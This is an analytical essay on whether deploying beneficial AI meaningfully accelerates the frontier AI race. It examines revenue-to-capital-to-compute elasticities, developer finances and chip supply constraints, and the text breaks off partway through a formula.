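# The argument that deploying beneficial AI barely speeds up the AI race

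## What the argument claims and the steps it depends on

Beneficial deployment means putting existing AI systems to uses with clear social value, rather than building more capable systems. For example, doctors at a hospital might use a language model to catch dangerous drug combinations, or staff at a ministry might use one to work through a backlog of benefit claims. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research group Forethought called for faster work on some more ambitious uses, such as AI that forecasts the effects of new technologies, helps rival parties negotiate, or checks whether states keep to a treaty. Forethought argues that the market will eventually produce many such tools, but that some have few paying customers and could come many months or even years late without a deliberate effort to speed them up.

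Critics worry that a push to deploy beneficial AI would also help the companies competing to build stronger models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), also sell access to them. When a health programme that runs on their models succeeds, the developers gain revenue, good publicity and experience of what works. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends work on AI tools for this purpose but concedes that it might add knowledge, hype and investment to AI research in general. That could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and leave less time to prepare for it.

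OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, presents much the same process as a business plan in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026): "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run their models. Friar made practical adoption OpenAI's focus for 2026 and wrote that the opportunity is largest in health, in science and among business customers. So at least some socially valuable uses are part of the business that pays for stronger models.

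80,000 Hours also gives the usual answer to the worry, which is that any hype these projects add will probably be "very insignificant" compared with the billions of dollars already going into AGI.

1. Beneficial deployment can hasten more powerful AI only by adding to what the race runs on: money, compute, skilled people, know-how, or the resolve of investors and rivals.
2. Commercial investment and rivalry between states already supply these things in quantities far beyond what any beneficial programme adds.
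3. Where the supply is already so large, a small addition changes the pace of progress by almost nothing, because others would have supplied it anyway or because progress no longer depends on having more of it.
4. So beneficial deployment barely changes how soon frontier developers reach a given level of capability.
5. The good that beneficial deployment does is not negligible, so the fear of speeding up the race is a weak reason to hold it back.

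Premise 2 is hard to dispute where money is concerned. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. A health programme that pays them $10 million a year accounts for 0.01% of that revenue. The problem is in premise 3, whose "or" joins two quite different claims.

### Replaceability and saturation

An action is replaceable if others would have done the same thing without it. *The fungibility question* (2024), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with a wedding registry. If great-aunt Sally buys the toaster on the list, another guest who was going to buy it won't, so the couple end up with one toaster whether or not she buys it. Her purchase is replaceable even though the couple badly need a toaster.

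Now suppose the couple already own two toasters and Sally, who never looks at registries, brings a third. No other guest would have brought one, so her gift doesn't replace another guest's. But the couple eat no more toast than before, because two toasters can handle all the bread they buy. This is saturation, where more of an input adds little because something else has become the limit.

A small formula keeps the two apart. Let *a* be the amount that someone adds, *r* the share of it that others would have supplied anyway, and *m* the effect of one more unit. The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens if the act is done and what would have happened without it, is then

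(1 − *r*) × *m* × *a*

Replaceability is the claim that *r* is close to 1, and saturation is the claim that *m* is close to 0. Either one is enough to make the result tiny. But *r* can also be negative, which makes the total effect larger than the original gift. For example, if early guests buy half a set of flatware, later guests may buy the rest so that the couple has enough. GiveWell calls this crowding in.

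Charities face both situations. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more donations because the Japanese government could pay for the best possible response itself. The surgery charity Smile Train was short of skilled surgeons, a problem that more money would not quickly fix, whether or not other donors were ready to give.

Replaceability also comes in degrees. For one malaria programme, GiveWell put the chance that another large funder would step in at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. This difference is an important reason GiveWell rates the programme at around 30 times the value of cash handouts in Sokoto but only around 11 times in Togo. Asked by a reader where such odds come from, a GiveWell staff member said they are necessarily subjective guesses. People who say of AI that "others would have done it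 anyway" are also guessing, usually without having talked to the other funders.

The two claims need different evidence. Replaceability depends on other people's plans, such as whether a developer would sell the same capacity to a bank if a hospital cancelled its subscription. Saturation depends on what is holding up progress. A developer with more money than it can turn into working chips gains little from another million dollars. Writers on AI don't always say which claim they mean. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post, the AI company Conjecture attacks the replaceability claim as a "dangerous argument" in a related debate about safety researchers whose work also makes AI more capable. The remark from 80,000 Hours about billions of dollars establishes neither claim by itself, because it only compares sizes, and every extra dollar could be new and useful even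 when the total is large.

### The argument as Forethought makes it

The fullest published statement of the argument, in Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), is more careful than the five steps above. It covers only applications that are "peripheral to core AI progress", such as automated negotiation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that such a tool can affect when transformative AI arrives in only two ways. It can hasten the arrival by adding to general hype and so increasing investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. They think the net effect is likely to be very small, and that other effects of well-chosen applications are very probably more important.

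The argument does not extend to applications that help automate research. Automating research in one field may make it easier to automate research in others, including AI, so Forethought accepts that the effect on timelines may be nontrivial and must be weighed against the benefit. This exception covers much of what Forethought recommends, since automated AI safety research is one of the applications it most wants to see.

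The judgement about peripheral tools comes without numbers and rests on only two channels, which seems too few. Revenue, which Friar puts at the centre of OpenAI's growth, is missing unless "investment" is meant to include what customers pay. Know-how, which 80,000 Hours mentions, is also missing. The conclusion may still be right, since a negotiation tool with a few hundred users probably has almost no effect through any channel. But "very small" needs a separate argument for each channel, and the answer is less obvious for larger programmes.

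### From use to earlier capability

The main channel has several links:

use → revenue → capital → compute → earlier capability

When a hospital subscribes to an AI system, the developer earns revenue. That revenue pays bills and reassures the investors and lenders who provide capital. The developer uses the capital to buy compute, and more compute lets it reach a given capability sooner. Economists who model AI use the same links. In the model behind *GATE* (2025), more investment leads to more computing resources, which lead to more capable systems. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), frontier compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense.

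The links are harder to measure than to name. Friar reports that OpenAI's compute rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025 while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures fit the chain, in which revenue funds more compute, but Friar concludes the reverse, that more compute let OpenAI serve more customers. Causation probably runs both ways, and the correlation can't show how much compute an extra dollar of revenue buys.

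Pass-through is the share of a change at one link that reaches the next. For example, it would be one half if making AI look a year more advanced today brought later milestones forward by only half a year. One commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggests this might happen because training people, building products and scaling up investment all take time.

For percentages, the matching idea is elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to study how far AI speeds up AI research, and its rule for combining them works for any causal chain. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum over all the routes.

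Here is the rule applied to invented numbers. Suppose a group of health programmes pays frontier developers $100 million a year, and none of this replaces other sales. If the developers' revenue is $100 billion, that increases it by 0.1 percent. Suppose also that each extra percent of revenue raises capital by 0.5 percent, each percent of capital raises compute by 0.6 percent, and each percent of compute raises the pace of progress by 0.5 percent. The product of these three elasticities is 0.15, so the pace rises by 0.015 percent. A capability that was 1,000 days away now arrives about three and a half hours sooner. If chips are so scarce that developers can't buy more at any price, the 0.6 becomes 0 and this route doesn't speed up progress, whatever the other numbers are.

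Besides bringing in money from customers, deployment can speed up the race by attracting investment directly. Suppose news of the programmes' success persuades investors to put in 0.05 percent more capital than they otherwise would. Because this second route starts with capital, only the last two elasticities apply, and it raises the pace by another 0.015 percent, doubling the total. This route would still work if revenue had no influence on capital, but a shortage of chips would block both routes because both depend on compute.

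Deployment could also speed up the race through rivals. A competitor alarmed by a successful deployment might move chips it already owns from serving customers to training a stronger model, which requires no new capital or chips. So a blocked link rules out only the routes that depend on it.

Deploying beneficial AI can even slow the race in some ways. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that compute spent on serving customers is not available for research. A surge of beneficial use could therefore slow a developer's research until it gets more chips.

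### Speed and danger

The argument concerns the speed of the race, meaning how soon frontier developers reach a given capability. Speed can change independently of danger, meaning how likely the race is to end in catastrophe. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's economic model of three competing labs, the accord does not slow the race, but the audits can still lower the risk. The model starts from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 53.6 percent if every lab had to put a quarter of its compute into safety research, with the labs still racing.

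Beneficial deployment could increase or reduce the danger. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that better tools for reaching agreements might relieve the competitive pressure that pushes developers to go as fast as they can. But a success that puts one developer well ahead could increase the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race and found that being behind drove players to unsafe development. Someone could therefore fully accept step 4 and still object to step 5, arguing that a programme makes the race more reckless without changing its speed.

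### Why a small share can still matter

The elasticities in the example describe the marginal effect of one more unit, which often differs from the average effect of all units so far. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding*, when extra money has diminishing returns, past averages overstate what the next dollar will do.

In Gan's model, a lab that gives half of its compute to research takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gives a quarter takes 22.1 months, which is far less than twice as long because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. Between a quarter and a half, each additional percentage point of compute saves about five days on average. At 50 percent, one more point saves only a little over three days.

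A programme's share of total spending gives neither of these figures, though it does lead to the right answer in one simple case. Another commenter on the Conjecture post argues that if AI progress grows at a steady exponential rate, a contribution shortens timelines by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. A contribution of one ten-thousandth of a year's progress would then bring everything after it forward by about 53 minutes.

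The inference assumes that a programme's effect on the race is proportional to its share of developers' revenue. A programme that supplies one ten-thousandth of that revenue might account for much more than one ten-thousandth of what persuades a hesitant investor or a nervous government. Its effect might also be much smaller than its revenue share if the supply of chips is what limits AI development.

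Even if the estimated shift is correct, whether it counts as small depends on the comparison, and the obvious one is with what the programme gains. Forethought's case for pushing beneficial tools assumes that a few weeks or months can matter a great deal, since they may determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. If the push shortens preparation time by an hour and brings such a tool forward by a month, the reply to the critics looks strong, but if it shortens preparation time by several weeks, the same reasoning starts to count against the push.

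## Whether more revenue leads to more frontier spending

Using AI can bring forward new capabilities by giving frontier developers more revenue to spend, but extra revenue has no such effect if they already have as much money as they can spend. Most of the argument about this has come from people wondering whether they should pay for a chatbot, so the examples tend to be $20 subscriptions rather than hospital contracts, though the same reasoning applies to both.

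### The dilution argument

One writer on the forum LessWrong, answering a question about the ethics of using ChatGPT, argues that a subscription adds nothing to OpenAI's research because the big AI companies aren't short of funding. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell that much stock. The subscriber's money probably raises the stock's price a little, but this only means that existing shareholders' stake shrinks less when the company issues new shares. The writer would reconsider if a customer's payments were large enough to matter or a boycott were big enough to notice.

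Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion and wants to raise $50 billion by selling shares. It has to give the buyers roughly 5 percent of the company. If new customers pay it $1 billion a year and investors value the company at 20 times its revenue, its value rises to $1,020 billion. It can then raise the same $50 billion by selling 4.9 percent. Its existing shareholders keep an extra tenth of a percentage point, and its spending on chips and researchers doesn't change. The developer also receives the customers' $1 billion, but if its spending plan is fixed, it can sell $1 billion less stock.

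All of this depends on the developer raising a fixed number of dollars. It might instead sell a fixed share of itself. If it sells 5 percent either way, the higher valuation brings in $51 billion. That is $1 billion more than it would have raised without the new customers, on top of what those customers paid.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is one example of a company raising more money when it could. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before trading began, offered 825 million shares from the company and some existing holders at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. According to the analyst Nick Patience, the shares sold for $83 and the sale raised about $81.3 billion, which implies some 980 million shares. At that price, 735 million shares would have raised $61 billion, but Anthropic accepted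 more dilution to raise more money. One sale doesn't prove much, and the extra cash may sit in the bank for years. Still, a company that wanted only a fixed sum would have sold fewer shares when the price rose.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gives another reason to think revenue matters, which is that subscriptions show investors that people will pay for the product. Developers may never earn back the enormous cost of training their models, and if everyone used the free version of ChatGPT, investors would expect smaller profits and become less enthusiastic. The commenter suggests thinking of a subscription as raising OpenAI's real and perceived ability to make money by one divided by the number of subscribers, instead of as a gift of $20.

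The weak point of the dilution argument is its assumption that investors will always buy the next billion dollars of stock. They buy it because they expect revenue. But "one divided by the number of subscribers" is an average, and some customers affect investors' expectations more than others. Investors have already allowed for the growth they expect, so a customer everyone had forecast changes nothing, while a customer in a field where they doubted anyone would pay might change their expectations a lot.

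### Dickens's model

In October 2025 Michael Dickens posted a model on the same forum that puts numbers on this link. Dickens wanted to know how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of paying a frontier developer. For each dollar paid, the model computes

offset = (valuation per dollar of revenue) × (capital raised per dollar of valuation) × (cost of cancelling all the harm) ÷ (developers' total spending)

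Dickens assumes that a company's valuation is 7 times its revenue, a typical multiple for startups in 2025. Anthropic's multiple at the time was 36, but Dickens attributes the difference to high hopes for future products rather than to current sales. He also assumes that companies raise 5 to 20 percent of their valuation, so each dollar of revenue leads to $0.35 to $1.40 of new capital. With Anthropic's multiple, it would be $1.80 to $7.20.

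These figures would imply a strong link between revenue and frontier spending. A health programme that pays $10 million a year would bring in another $3.5 million to $14 million from investors.

The rest of the model converts this into an offsetting donation. Dickens guesses that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would cancel the harm that AI companies do. He estimates that those companies will spend $66 billion in 2026. The resulting mean offset is $0.87 per dollar, and the median is $0.06.

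The mean and median differ so much because the model multiplies several very uncertain numbers. When a few of them are high at once, the product is enormous, and these rare cases raise the mean but not the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided shape that such products usually have, about seven in eight are below the mean.

The mean also depends on values that Dickens doesn't defend. With every input at the top of its stated range, including the multiple of 36, the offset is $1.09. Half of the results are at or below $0.06, so if the rest were no higher than $1.09, the mean would be at most about $0.58. To reach a mean of $0.87, the simulation has to draw numbers from well outside the ranges in the text. In principle, someone who cares about expected harm should use the mean, but here it reflects the tails of the guesses more than it reflects AI companies.

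The $66 billion estimate is also far too low now. Dickens added up what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised in 2025, and assumed that the money would last 18 months and that the three made up half of all spending. Those inputs actually give $84 billion, but that is far too low as well. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which puts the company on course for more than $50 billion in the year. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If its revenue for the year is around $35 billion, it will spend about $80 billion, bringing the total for these two developers alone to roughly $130 billion.

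A broader measure is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which build most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their guidance for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. This total includes some non-AI spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses. It can't be added to the developers' spending, because the developers rent many of the same data centres.

| Yearly spending put into the model | Mean offset per $1 | Median offset per $1 |
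|---|---|---|
| Dickens's estimate, $66 billion | $0.87 | $0.06 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, about $130 billion | $0.44 | $0.03 |
| Four technology companies' capital spending, about $730 billion | $0.08 | about half a cent |

The offset for subscribers falls in these calculations because only one input changes. Dickens bases the cost of cancelling the harm on today's safety budgets. If AI companies spend ten times as much as he thought, cancelling the harm probably costs more too, and the offset might not fall at all.

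The first two inputs to the link between revenue and capital have a more basic problem. Multiplying valuation per dollar of revenue by capital per dollar of valuation cancels out the valuation and leaves capital per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's listing valued the company at close to $1,500 billion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, and raised $81.3 billion, a little over 5 percent of the valuation. Multiplying these two ratios gives about $1.20 of capital per dollar of revenue, the same result as dividing the capital raised by revenue directly.

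That describes Anthropic's finances well, but it is an average. Dickens assumes that the next dollar of revenue attracts as much capital as the average earlier dollar did, which means that the elasticity of capital with respect to revenue is 1. The LessWrong writer's dilution argument relies on an elasticity of 0. In the invented example of the $100 million health programmes, the elasticity was 0.5, and the programmes brought a capability forward by three and a half hours through this route. An elasticity of 1 would bring it forward by about seven hours, and an elasticity of 0 would not bring it forward at all.

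Investors pay 20 times revenue because they expect it to continue and grow, so a one-year pilot project that nobody expects to renew shouldn't add 20 times its price to a company's value, or even 7 times. Dickens replies that an extra dollar this year is also an extra dollar of growth over last year, and that investors care most about growth. That would hold for a year or so, until the pilot ends and the loss of that dollar reduces growth.

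### The companies with the most money

The spending of the four technology companies at first looks like strong evidence for saturation. Fitzgerald reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and that they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Amazon told investors that it could fund its plan. When Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries of data centre capacity, so its limit was physical supply rather than cash, at least at the margin.

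But the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Without spare profits, a company has to pay for data centres by drawing down its savings, borrowing or selling stock, and lenders and investors will want to know what the data centres earn. These companies can borrow a great deal, so they are not short of money now, but they are much closer than they were in 2025 to the point where revenue from AI matters to their spending.

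Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Google could support a very large AI budget without any revenue from hospitals, so a health programme that pays for its Gemini models could affect Google's spending only by changing what managers think AI is worth.

### What limits Anthropic

Anthropic's finances are easier to assess because the company had to publish a prospectus, called an S-1, before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had spent very little of its investors' money because customers' payments were covering its costs. In the first half of the year, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

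If a company has $131 billion in the bank and its daily business adds to that, another $10 million doesn't let it do anything this year that it couldn't do already. This supports the dilution argument more strongly than any comparison of sizes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended version of the filing that Anthropic had about 250 customers who each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months.

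Anthropic's own account also suggests that compute supply holds it back. In its prospectus, quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic says that developing frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for it is "intensely competitive". Some of its main suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build their own AI and might keep scarce capacity for themselves. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Anthropic's Claude models had had work slowed or blocked by usage or capacity limits in the previous month, against 37 percent for ChatGPT. A hospital that signs up for Claude in these conditions may partly displace another customer's use instead of adding to the total.

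Companies could still get some extra compute by paying more for it. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. That expense was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. This doesn't show that the spending increased the world's supply of chips.

Anthropic's available funds cover its spending commitments for the coming year, but not those over a longer period. Including commitments signed shortly after the end of September, it had promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), and nearly half before the end of 2030. Nolan puts Anthropic's cash, investments and available credit at $146.6 billion,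 about twice the amount due in the coming year, and the listing has since added close to $80 billion.

After that, Anthropic needs revenue from customers. Half of $895 billion over a little more than four years is about $105 billion a year, which is well above the company's current annual revenue and doesn't include salaries or other expenses. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending. Anthropic broadly agrees. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

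AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions. Anthropic would presumably cut this spending first if revenue fell short. It will sign more commitments if revenue is higher than expected. Its commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the filing.

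So for Anthropic the answer depends on when the spending happens. This year's compute depends on existing contracts and on what suppliers can deliver. For 2029, Anthropic has yet to sign some contracts and could still drop others, and it will decide based on how fast revenue is growing. A customer who starts paying today therefore affects spending on compute for 2029 much more than spending on compute for this year.

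The form of a contract therefore matters too. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can stop with little or no notice. Kahn notes that the company has been trying to move businesses to multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for fixed minimum payments. If a ministry signs such a deal, Anthropic can plan around the revenue, whereas monthly payments might stop before the next data centre opens.

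According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It spent $9.7 billion, about 60 cents per dollar, on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future models. Dickens's model uses only total spending, without this split. These figures are also averages, but they show that most of the revenue isn't spent on serving customers.

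### OpenAI's shortfall

The dilution argument was originally about OpenAI, and the company's recent finances are a test of it. Forlini's December article on OpenAI's revenue cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what OpenAI had expected. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the amount it sought and its proposed valuation.

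OpenAI cut the amount it sought to raise as well as its valuation, which a company that can always sell another billion dollars of stock shouldn't have to do. As the LessWrong writer would say, it could presumably still find the money at a low enough price, and existing shareholders would bear the cost. But at some point those shareholders would rather the company spend less than sell stock at that price. OpenAI seems to treat its valuation and the amount it raises as connected.

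OpenAI's annual revenue rate of $50 billion is 20 percent under target, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion and a shortfall of $12.5 billion a year. If the whole $20 billion round fell through, and missing revenue were the only cause, OpenAI would lose $1.60 of capital for each missing dollar of revenue, slightly above Dickens's range of $0.35 to $1.40. The figure would be higher if it included the money OpenAI had already stopped asking for, and much lower if the round closed after all. It is also doubtful that missing revenue is the only cause. Early testers disliked OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and rivals were gaining ground. Either could put investors off directly, as well as by reducing revenue.

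A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at $45 billion a year. If that money is available to spend, the failure of a $20 billion round wouldn't force OpenAI to cancel anything in 2027. It would make the company more careful about what it promises for 2029 and later, much like Anthropic.

Shares in other companies also fell on December 4, 2026, the day the report came out. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 8 percent, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, fell 12 percent. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee the day before, and Forlini attributes part of the turmoil to that. CoreWeave's business depends on Nvidia, so the testimony may have affected its shares too. The falls therefore don't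 reliably show how much investors thought AI spending depended on revenue.

Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day. If investors had concluded that customers were losing interest in AI, its shares should have fallen too. It seems more likely that they thought OpenAI was losing customers to competitors, which would shift revenue between companies without reducing the total much.

A shortage of money is easiest to see at CoreWeave and similar firms. Patience wrote in November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15 percent, which implies that lenders see a serious chance of not being repaid. Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a small supplier, after Lambda missed a deadline for a lease. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another small supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found. So a developer can have plenty of cash while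 some of the companies that are supposed to build its data centres can't get a loan. Lenders to these companies consider whether the developers will be able to pay, which depends on the developers' revenue.

### Revenue as a reason to spend

Revenue affects whether developers want to spend more, as well as whether they can afford to. A company with unlimited cash would still not build another data centre if it expected nobody to pay for its output. The dilution argument doesn't address this incentive, because it only covers what developers can afford.

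The best evidence on this second effect comes from medicines. Big drug companies are rarely short of cash, and economists have studied whether they invent more drugs for a disease when the market for those drugs grows. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to test this. As baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew for reasons unrelated to progress in chemistry. They found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to roughly 4 to 6 percent more new drugs.

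Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015) found a far smaller effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They looked at expected sales across many countries and counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient not found in any earlier drug. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, so a 10 percent larger market leads to about 2.3 percent more such drugs. On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion in additional revenue to support it.

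Part of the gap comes from what each team measured. Population trends are visible decades ahead, so when the number of 50-year-olds rises by 1 percent today, a drug company may expect a much bigger rise in sales later. Acemoglu and Linn's measure would then count the company's response to the bigger rise as a response to the 1 percent rise. Their main count also includes new drugs that are not new chemical entities. These drugs are cheaper to produce, although Acemoglu and Linn found large effects for new molecules as well.

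The lower figure is easier to believe. If a market grows by 1 percent and the number of drugs competing in it grows by 4 percent, each drug earns about 3 percent less on average. Companies wouldn't keep adding drugs at that rate for long unless drugs were also getting cheaper to develop. An elasticity below 1 makes more sense because the easy discoveries come first and each further drug costs more to find.

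Neither number can be used directly for the link from revenue to capital, because both teams counted drugs, not research dollars, so their elasticities already include the difficulty of turning money into discoveries. The nearest equivalent in AI is the whole chain from revenue to the pace of progress. As a rough comparison, using 0.23 for that chain in the example of the $100 million health programmes would make a capability that was 1,000 days away arrive five and a half hours sooner.

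Spending on frontier AI may respond less to market size than drug research does. Both studies compare types of medicine, and when the market for heart drugs grows, a company can move chemists over from antibiotics. Some of the measured effect is therefore research moving between fields, not extra research. A frontier developer trains one general model for hospitals, banks and programmers alike, so there is no separate field of hospital AI for researchers to move into. Patents also protect a new drug for years, while a rival can overtake a new AI model within months, so AI developers keep less of the added revenue from a larger market.

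On the other hand, a drug takes ten years or more to reach patients, and AI companies react much faster. Investment in AI surged after ChatGPT showed that the public wanted such a product. The drug studies at least make it hard to argue that research stops responding to revenue once companies are rich, since drug companies were rich and their research still responded.

### Who is short of money, and when

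As of December 2026, the leading developers all have enough cash for next year's plans. Google and Meta can borrow against very large advertising businesses. Anthropic has more money than it can quickly turn into working chips. OpenAI has enough for now but has begun to find it harder to raise money, so a change in revenue would affect its spending soonest.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and its operations used up $1.5 billion in the first half of that year. Investors had to cover the gap and could have refused. A customer paying $10 million a year then provided about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, a customer paying the same amount provided about 0.015 percent, and Anthropic no longer needed the money to get through the year.

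Anthropic's financial position could reverse just as quickly. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, and the company expects growth to slow further. If revenue levels off while compute payments keep rising, the reserves that now make an extra dollar irrelevant will last a few years at most. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 70 percent of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven largest infrastructure deals is non-cancellable, so the company would have to cut spending it hadn't yet committed to, including future training runs. A large public contract signed in such a year could prevent some of those cuts, even if an identical contract signed today would only add to the company's reserves.

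## Whether more spending produces more computing power

A developer with more money to spend on compute still needs manufacturers to be able to make the chips. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production has become the tightest limit on how fast AI companies can expand. If the factories are already running at full capacity, an extra billion dollars mostly raises the price of chips they would have made anyway.

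A chip shortage would be a stronger kind of saturation than Anthropic's ample funding, because it would limit every developer at once, however much money they had.

### How much of the money goes into higher prices

Suppose new users appear, so that buyers would want *d* percent more compute if the price stayed the same. The price then rises, which leads chipmakers to produce more and buyers to want less. Let *S* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which production grows when the price rises by 1 percent. Let *D* be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut back. If the price rises by *p* percent, production grows by *S* × *p* and the amount that buyers want grows by *d* − *D* × *p*. The market settles where these are equal:

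*S* × *p* = *d* − *D* × *p*, so *p* = *d* / (*S* + *D*)

Production therefore grows by

*d* × *S* / (*S* + *D*)

CNAS calls the supply of chips "inelastic" in the short term but gives no figure, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose demand rises by 1 percent and *D* is 1. In the short run, when chipmakers can do little more than increase output from their existing plants, *S* might be 0.2. Compute would then grow by 0.17 percent and the price would rise by 0.83 percent. Once chipmakers have had time to build new plants, *S* might be 2, and compute would grow by 0.67 percent.

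With *D* at 1, total spending rises by the full 1 percent in both cases. In the short run, about five-sixths of the extra money goes to higher prices for the same chips. The estimate for the hypothetical health programmes that paid developers $100 million a year used 0.6 percent more compute for each 1 percent increase in capital, which corresponds to an *S* of 1.5. With an *S* of 0.2, the programmes' effect through revenue would shrink from three and a half hours to about one hour.

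Companies are already paying more for the same equipment. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that higher component prices account for about $25 billion, or 13 percent, of Microsoft's $190 billion spending forecast. Meta gave the same reason for adding $10 billion to its forecast. CNAS found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago, although old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive.

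These prices show that a good part of the extra spending hasn't bought extra chips. But they don't give the value of *S*, because production was also growing, partly from investments that chipmakers had made years earlier.

### Who gives up the compute

Now suppose hospitals start using 1,000 chips' worth of compute. With an *S* of 0.2, chipmakers produce only 167 more chips. The other 833 come from users who cut back because compute has become more expensive.

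Some of those users may be training frontier models. If frontier research and training take up 30 percent of the world's AI compute and respond to prices as other uses do, they lose 250 chips, so the hospitals slow frontier research slightly. The 30 percent is a guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, including compute for serving customers. Developers afraid of falling behind probably cut back less than other buyers. If they are half as sensitive to the price, research loses 125 chips.

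The others who lose out might be running video recommendations or doing something as useful as what the hospitals do. CNAS worries about academic researchers, who can't pay what the big companies pay. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute, in a year when private companies are investing about 23,000 times as much. A new medical chatbot could therefore displace some medical research at a university.

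### Frontier developers can outbid other users

The 1,000 chips cover only the hospitals' own use. The hospitals also pay the developer, which may spend the money on compute for research. Even during a chip shortage, the developer can get more compute if it outbids other users for existing chips.

Suppose frontier developers use a share *f* of the world's compute and spend 1 percent more on it. Total demand rises by only *f* percent, so the price rises by *f* / (*S* + *D*) percent. With *D* at 1, their own compute grows by 1 percent minus that price rise:

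1 − *f* / (*S* + 1)

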